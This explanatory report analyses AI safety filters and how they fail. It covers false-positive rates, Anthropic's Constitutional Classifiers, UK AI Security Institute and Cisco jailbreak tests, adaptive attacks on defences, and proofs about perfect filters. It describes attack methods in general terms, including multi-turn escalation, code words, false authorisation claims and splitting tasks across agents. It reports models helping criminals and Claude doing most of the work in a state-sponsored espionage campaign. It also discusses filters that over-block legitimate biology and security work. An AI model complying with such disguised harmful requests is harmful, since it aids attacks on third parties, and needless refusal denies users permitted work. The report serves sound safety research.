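| Middle (*d* = 95%, *f* = 0.5%) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High (*d* = 80%, *f* = 0.05%) | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 14% |

A filter can be well set even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. At the middle threshold, the service blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, which may be acceptable if the harmful one could contribute to a nerve agent attack. But moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops only four more harmful requests and blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones, or more than 6,000 for each additional harmful one stopped, so a company can be right to run a filter and still set its threshold too low.

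Test results can hide how often a filter blocks harmless requests, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful material than real traffic does. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear weapons questions with the NNSA, the American agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. In preliminary testing on hundreds of synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8 percent of the weapons questions with no false positives, and 96.2 percent of its labels were right. Those figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. If there were 400 prompts, for example, about 108 were harmless. By the 3/*n* rule, zero errors on 108 prompts is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3 percent, which would wrongly block almost 30,000 of every million ordinary requests. The real rate may be far lower, but this test was too small to show it.

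### Word lists, guard models and probes

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Burt and colleagues point out that word lists are popular because they are cheap and fast. Both matter because a filter has to run every time someone uses the system. But a list that contains "nerve agent" blocks a nurse's question that uses the term, and lets through a request for the same substance under a name that isn't on the list.

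A guard model is a separate language model trained to judge text, so it can use context to distinguish text about treatment from text about manufacture. It takes more computation, because a second model has to process everything. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites measured delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various guard models.

A probe works on the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so reusing them costs very little. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

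score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small guard model needs about 8 billion.

A probe that checks an answer while the model is still generating it needs careful training, because each training label covers the whole answer. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that opening as 50 percent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that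 one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

Khatri and colleagues trained a somewhat larger probe, with 12.6 million parameters, on the final layer of an open-weight 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one dataset, it caught 98.5 percent of harmful prompts, and 99.7 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On two others, it caught about 81 percent, and around 85 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Those two results are competitive with several guard models hundreds of times its size. The probe ran in under a millisecond.

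Khatri and colleagues argue that a user can't access a signal inside the model, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* similarly says that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. That may be true, but an attacker doesn't need to read the activations and may succeed just by trying different wordings and noticing which ones get an answer. Khatri and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because they left the jailbreaks out of their best-scoring dataset and put off adversarial testing to future work.

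### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters in commercial use. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written policy, or "constitution", lists harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. To create training data for the filters, Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests in each category and answers to them. They produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent further attacks, and added a large pool of ordinary harmless text. They found that the harmless categories were essential for keeping wrongful refusals down.

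The team trained an input filter and an output filter on this material. The output filter estimates *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁ … *t*ₖ), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (*y* = 1) given its first *k* tokens. If the estimate exceeds the threshold at any token, the answer stops there.

The paper's abstract combines good results from two different systems. The first was a prototype that 405 invited people could attack for bounties of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, and none contained one, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a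 rate that the team calls impractical and that probably made the prototype harder to jailbreak.

The second system had a much longer list of harmless categories and smaller classifiers that needed less computation, and it covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 percent. The team reports only automated tests of this version, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques kept out of the training data. Against a model with refusal training, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

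The 86 percent figure covers only attacks that had already worked on a model with no refusal training, because the team discarded the rest. Ordinary harmful requests would succeed far less often. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations and represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

To separate the effects of the safeguards, the team also replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts against several versions of the system and counted the share that drew a harmful answer. With no safeguards, the share was only about 16 percent, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them. The filters accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts. Refusal training lowered the share to 14 percent, an input filter to 2 percent, and both filters together to 0.5 percent.

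Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a similar model. Attackers who can retry failed steps would have a higher chance.

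### What the 2026 successor changed

In further testing, two types of attack got past these filters. One scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, and the other had the model disguise its answer. Both tend to make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one such attack, but only to 49 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues infer from this gap that attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

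They responded by replacing the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, making code words much less effective. This increased the filters' computation by half. To reduce it, they added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange first and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, which passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. Its false alarms mostly just add computing time, because the second stage can overrule them. The final score for the exchanges passed on combines the probe and the exchange classifier almost equally, which works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

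The team had people try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of filters (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
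| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the added computing is about 1 percent of the computing needed to run a large model, down from 23.7 percent.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, whereas the 2025 design's rate would have produced about four, but luck could explain the difference. The versions also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and bounties over time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version in about 1,736 hours, but outside experts with automated tools found some in the two-stage cascade. Anthropic also says a bug bounty on the first generation produced a universal jailbreak, though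 Sharma and colleagues count none in theirs.

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop, but the older figure comes from the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2025 design themselves, it refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The simpler cascade refused even less. Anthropic's summary presents the 0.05 percent as a rate for harmless queries, but it counts every refusal, including correct ones. This makes little difference if harmful requests are as rare as in the example above.

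### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has also used a two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2025 documents, report that a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous field such as biology, and a second one that needs more compute then examines the conversations that do. The first stage of Anthropic's design looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content rather than for a topic.

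OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, describes tests of refusal training with the production filters switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. This suggests that better training can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. In one of the jailbreak tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts. This test is stricter than one that measures an average success rate, and closer to what a determined attacker would do.

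OpenAI built its main test sets from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, and they can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of 0.05 percent, which is for a filter working on everyday requests.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a particular user will be refused. If a system refuses one request in 2,000, most people will hardly notice, but the filter may block a toxicologist's requests every day.

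Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. A weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, and users saw a notice. Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all users and topics, but biologists found the model close to useless for their work. Anthropic told developers that the checks were "deliberately conservative" and that benign technical work would sometimes trigger them.

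In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. It expected the biggest improvements on doctors' clinical tasks and on questions about symptoms and lab results, so patients and doctors had evidently been among those blocked. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The nurse's question falls in between, because treating a patient is clinical work, which the new filter should allow, but nerve agents belong to toxicology.

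Anthropic argues that dangerous and valuable biology often look alike. For instance, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The company also says that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. These are reasonable arguments for a broad filter at launch, but if a few weeks of rewriting could remove 85 percent of the diversions while the filter still generally caught dangerous requests, as Anthropic says it does, then the original was much broader than it needed to be. The announcement gives no false positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless requests the company turned away for each dangerous one.

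Filters can also interrupt legitimate security research. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 classes malware analysis, which means taking malware apart to understand it, as a benign use. Yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, warns that the filters on its generally available models may interrupt this work, as well as checks on whether a security flaw is exploitable. Anthropic lets professionals apply for less restrictive filters once it has verified who they are.

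The filters also interfere with testing of the models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or the system passed them to the weaker model. A score from such a test partly reflects the behaviour of the filter and the weaker model.

On Opus 5.5, a newer model with similar biology filters, Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before any answer appears. It says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, though it doesn't publish the rates. A researcher whose harmless question triggers the filter pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

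## How often do refusals and filters fail against someone who is trying?

Most of the failure rates so far come from companies that tested their own safeguards. Outsiders who tested them have nearly always found a way through, and their results differ mainly in how much work it took.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. In its safeguard tests, staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares these to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information out of a model.

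The UK AI Security Institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated December 18, 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards, so these attacks did not reduce accuracy, unlike some attacks on Claude Opus 4.

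The institute also timed how long its experts took to break the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the increase to better safety training, extra real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

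This is good evidence that safeguards can improve, but it compares only two systems, so it doesn't give a rate of improvement. It also measures how long specialists took, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. It counts an attack as successful when the model complies, whether or not a novice could use the answer.

Progress elsewhere has been patchier. Some recent systems still failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Even on a well-defended model, the testers usually found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biology, and models answered some malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. A more capable model is not necessarily a safer one. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the correlation was minimal (*R*² = 0.097), so differences in capability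 accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the defences.

The institute continued to bypass safeguards in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

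Hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets past the model's refusals has therefore fallen from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, but an attacker who learns which attacks succeed will use only those.

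### One message or a whole conversation

Many standard safety tests send a model one message and grade one reply. Real attackers can read the reply and try again. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test for Cisco on 15 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They sent each model 2,006 single messages. They also made 6,986 attacks in conversations, or about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to each reply. An attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's objective under Cisco's labelling rules. These are some of the results:

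| Model | Single messages that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single messages, but in conversation, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often. A refusal helps the attacker see what to change. The model's earlier answers also become part of the prompt, so if a conversation has drifted slowly towards a forbidden subject, the next request may look similar to those the model has already answered.

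Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, resisted attacks much better in conversation than in single-message tests. A single-message score therefore usually understates the risk but can also overstate it, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved attackers' success rate against Grok in conversation. A customer of a product built on Grok might never learn whether the operator turned it on.

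Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a product would add, so these percentages don't describe the products most people use. Their team also chose prompts partly for their likelihood of success, and the forbidden content ranged from murder to profanity, so some successes were trivial. The percentages are shares of attacks, though, and conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations in which at least one worked may well be higher. Cisco has a reason to publicise weaknesses because it sells AI security products, but its earlier study of eight open-weight models showed the same pattern. In that study, attacks over a whole conversation succeeded between two and ten times as often as single messages, and up to 92.78 percent of the time, according to DIGIT.

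Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from three finished products, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They did so within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions. The headline also says success rates "hit 88%". That matches the May figure for Grok with reasoning off, which covers all kinds of forbidden content, so it doesn't show that chatbots answer 88% of bioweapon questions.

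### Twelve defences, tested again

Researchers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed each attack for a particular defence and revised it after each failure.

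| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt, or marks or repeats the trusted parts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Puts a separate filter before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
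| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Beaten in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On fixed lists of known attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1 percent, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent.

In each attack, a program or a person repeatedly proposed inputs, saw how close they came to working, and changed the most promising ones. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the people as a group succeeded every time.

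These rates are the share of test cases that an attack eventually broke, so they don't mean that nine out of ten attempts work. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their program had access to each filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't see. But people in the competition had less feedback and still got 123 prompt injections past the filters in the strictest setting. More important for this section, only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The others were tested against prompt injection. The benchmarks also differed, so the table doesn't show which defence is best.

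A defence can do well on a fixed list of attacks but badly against a determined attacker because the fixed test measures the attacks' average success, while the attacker needs only one that works. A hypothetical filter that misses 1 in 10,000 wordings will very probably stop all 500 that testers try at random, but will very probably miss at least one of the 30,000 that an attacker's program tries. The attacker can then reuse and share the wording that worked. Feedback makes the search much faster than random guessing.

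Fixed lists of attacks also become outdated. They contain attacks that worked on older models, and developers often train new defences on similar examples, so a defence may learn to recognise those examples and little else. Image-recognition researchers had found years earlier that training a system on a fixed set of manipulated images didn't protect it from new ones. Only training that kept generating new attacks against the current version of the system made a meaningful difference, and only for the kinds of attack it generated.

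According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI uses both kinds of test: it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, and it runs new automated attacks. Repeating old jailbreaks is a sensible way to check that an update hasn't reintroduced a known vulnerability, but it gives little evidence about vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

### What worked for real attackers

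Criminals seem to need much less ingenuity than the testers do. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, analyzes logs left behind by hackers using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs and concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection".

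False claims of authorisation were among the most common reasons refusals failed. Users claimed to own the equipment or to be taking part in a contest, and the model often accepted these claims, which it couldn't check. In one case, a man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of people. The model correctly objected that many of them had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection when he claimed that they were former users of his site.

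Other attackers split a forbidden task into permitted parts. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. It also found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

The same operators disguised their intent by describing the work in neutral terms. Filters have trouble with this for the same reason they have trouble with prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues note that many successful injection attacks contain nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many more harmless requests. Better training data won't help much if harmful and harmless text are nearly identical.

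When requests escalate over many turns, a refusal can come too late. One user with little programming skill asked for help testing the defences of his home network. The model complied, and it emerged later that he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs and was building a tool to knock websites offline. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already written the basic tool.

The best-documented case so far combined two of these approaches. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms doing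 defensive tests, and their software split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Claude's refusal training failed here, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product, though much of it is unflattering and the company had little reason to invent it.

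Neither source shows how often safeguards fail in practice. Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their logs. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to analyse, which makes guardrails look weaker than they are. Skilled attackers who remove their traces are also missing from the sample, and some of the users Talos did study may have had permission for what they did. In one session, a model refused to test a company's systems without evidence of authorisation. In another case, a user met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored one, which then helped him steal a database with more than 1,300 users.

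A difference in subject matter also helps reconcile Talos's findings with the UK AI Security Institute's seven-hour result. That result concerned biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended subjects, while the logs are mostly about hacking and fraud. The institute suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. Thousands of people break into computers as part of a legitimate job, so a developer who blocked hacking requests as firmly as requests about nerve agents would lose them as customers.

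### Do layers multiply protection?

Developers often respond to such results by pointing to defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 in 1,000 attacks gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(all three miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

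An attack that gets past one layer may be unusually good at getting past the others. If three layers each miss 1 in 10 attacks overall, but an attack that passes the first has an even chance of passing each of the other two, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40 attacks, will succeed. That is 25 times the 1 in 1,000 that would succeed if the layers failed independently.

Ordinary filters can produce this result. Suppose that 80 percent of attacks are crude and all three layers always catch them. The other 20 percent are well disguised, and each layer independently misses half of those. Each layer then misses only 10 percent of all attacks, which looks good when it is tested separately. But a disguised attack has a 0.5³, or 1 in 8, chance of getting past all three, so 1 in 40 of all attacks gets through. A skilled attacker has no reason to send crude attacks, so the relevant rate for them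 is 1 in 8.

Few studies measure this directly. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past the filters even when they combined several, and that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. Three of the four filters they tested used a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so those three probably have similar blind spots.

Sharma and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they replayed bounty hunters' prompts against Anthropic's filters. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer without safeguards, about one in eight got past the input filter, and about a quarter of those also got past the output filter. The output filter therefore missed a larger share of the prompts that reached it than the input filter did, but these figures can't show whether the filters' failures were correlated or the output filter was simply weaker on these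 prompts.

Universal jailbreaks are stronger evidence that safeguard failures are correlated. When an attacker has one, as the institute did for GPT-5.5, the safeguards that act during the conversation fail together on request after request, a rate far higher than 1 in 40.

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt can beat the layers one at a time. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past each of three independent layers (again an invented figure). Beating all three at once would take about a million attempts on average, but beating them separately, and keeping what worked, would take about 300. Services therefore have a reason to hide which safeguard stopped a request, though this also leaves honest users guessing what they did wrong.

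On this evidence, for layers that judge the same text, 1 in 40 is a better estimate than 1 in 1,000. A false claim of authorisation can get past both the model and the filters because none of them can verify it. Failures should be less correlated between layers that use different information. GTG-1002's individual tasks looked legitimate, but thousands of requests, at several per second, did not look like a person at work. Monitoring that pattern probably helped much more than a fourth text filter would have.

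### The case for imperfect safeguards

Safeguards can still be useful if they stop only some attacks. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most people who might misuse a chatbot won't spend seven hours trying to get around its safeguards, and many wouldn't know how.

Detection helps even against attackers who would get through eventually. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account closed. Without closures, a patient attacker is bound to succeed in the end. With them, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is

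0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

The attacker can open another account and start again, but would need about 11 accounts on average. That makes an attack slower, more expensive and more conspicuous, provided new accounts aren't free and anonymous.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare, for example by using the same models to find and repair security flaws before criminals exploit them.

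How well safeguards hold up depends heavily on how fast developers fix the weaknesses that testers and attackers find. The first person to discover a jailbreak may spend seven hours on it, but once it is published, anyone can use it in minutes until the developer fixes it. The institute's ten-minute result came from a public weakness of this kind. Safeguards also delay attackers less when they can switch to a model that has none, and the institute, citing outside data, put the gap between open and closed models at only four to eight months.

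## Could a better filter be perfect?

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Current filters are therefore imperfect, but a better one might still exist. Several researchers have tried to prove that no filter can be perfect. Some of their proofs are sound but rule out less than they first seem to, and the most publicised proof does not support its conclusion.

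### When a perfect filter exists

A filter that blocks everything never lets harmful text through, and a filter that blocks nothing never stops a harmless user. A perfect filter would make neither mistake. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint dated November 5, work out when such a filter can exist. They start with some definitions:

- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite string of text. It stands for the language model. It is "full" if every possible finite string is its output for some prompt and seed.
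- A policy is a set of strings, namely the forbidden outputs.
- A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. It stands for the filter, and it may itself be a language model.
- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both.

The result also depends on the older idea of decidability. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string, finish, and correctly answer whether the string is forbidden, even if that takes a billion years. If a policy is undecidable, no such algorithm exists.

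The theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide the policy, an exact guard can run that algorithm on each output and block whatever is forbidden. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some string *w* is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so we run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces *w*. This search always ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard that prompt and *w*, and its verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This procedure decides the policy for every string, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard.

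A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. For the same reason, a guard that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that never blocks a permitted output must pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

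The proof is short because an exact guard and a decision algorithm are nearly the same thing. The theorem is still useful because it shows that whether a perfect filter is possible depends on how the policy is written. Such a filter is easy to build for some policies and impossible for others.

### Three policies

Suppose a policy forbids any output that contains a phrase from a fixed list. A simple program that reads each output once, character by character, can be a perfect filter for this policy, even though the policy forbids infinitely many outputs. But the filter enforces only the list, so it permits a harmful answer that avoids the listed phrases.

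Now suppose the policy forbids any program that would delete a shop's customer database when run. This is closer to what people want from a filter on an AI system that writes code, but no exact guard for it exists. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this question for every program.

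For any program *M*, we can write a second program that runs *M* in isolation and then, if *M* stops, deletes the database. The second program is harmful if and only if *M* stops, so an exact guard could be used to solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so an exact guard cannot exist.

A guard could run the program in isolation. This would eventually expose every harmful program, but a database that is still intact after a year wouldn't show that the program is safe. The shop could instead forbid only programs that delete the database within their first million steps. A guard can enforce that policy exactly by running each program for a million steps, but the policy permits programs that delete the database later.

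Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages that would lead a recipient to do harm. Their proof requires a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do this, and the researchers state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

The third policy forbids an action, deleting the database. An action monitor (a program outside the model that checks each action before it happens and can block it) enforces the policy while the code runs. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything, so it can let the program containing *M* run indefinitely. If *M* never stops, there is nothing to block, and if *M* does stop, the monitor blocks the deletion when the program attempts it. The monitor is exact because it prevents every deletion and never interrupts a program that wasn't about to delete the database.

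This works only if somebody can list the harmful actions in advance, the monitor can detect and stop every one of them, and the harm is in the action itself. Whether sending an email defrauds somebody, for example, depends on the email's text. If the monitor has to check that text before letting the email go, and the policy on the text is undecidable, then the monitor can't enforce the policy exactly, just as a filter can't.

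They also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can always determine from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. This is true even if the policy is just a list of banned phrases. Someone certifying filters may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound.

### The NIST proof

Vassilev (2025) reaches a more sweeping conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. He is a senior scientist at NIST, the American standards institute, whose June 2026 announcement of the article quoted him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST itself concluded that for any set of rules, some prompt will get an AI system to ignore them. The trade press repeated this as an established result, for example in Help Net Security's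 *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

Vassilev's theorem is about checkers. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to the theorem, for every checker there is some truth related to the policy that the checker will not accept, whatever proof it receives. This adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in a form that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The preprint's proof runs as follows:

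1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that also belongs in it.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and for each prompt *x* in Γ consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many *x*.
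3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some *x*. Then a search program could go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print the *x* in question.
4. The search program is short. Only the number *n* varies, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 30 bits if *n* is a billion. So for large *n*, a program much shorter than *n* has printed an *x* that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts any of these statements.

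The reasoning up to this point is essentially Chaitin's, and it validly shows that some truths have no proof. But Vassilev's conclusion that there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy doesn't follow. The unprovable truths concern the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, not whether *x* is harmful or whether a filter lets it through. Besides, every *x* in the proof comes from Γ, so the policy blocks it by definition.

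A filter that blocks every prompt shows the problem. Γ then contains all prompts, and the theorem still holds because, for some prompts, the checker can't verify the length of the shortest program that prints them. Yet no prompt gets past the filter. Such a filter is useless, but a help desk that answers only 100 approved questions and blocks everything else is also a counterexample, and it could be useful with a finite set of rules. A finite rule can cover infinitely many prompts, so a finite set of rules doesn't fail just because language is endlessly varied.

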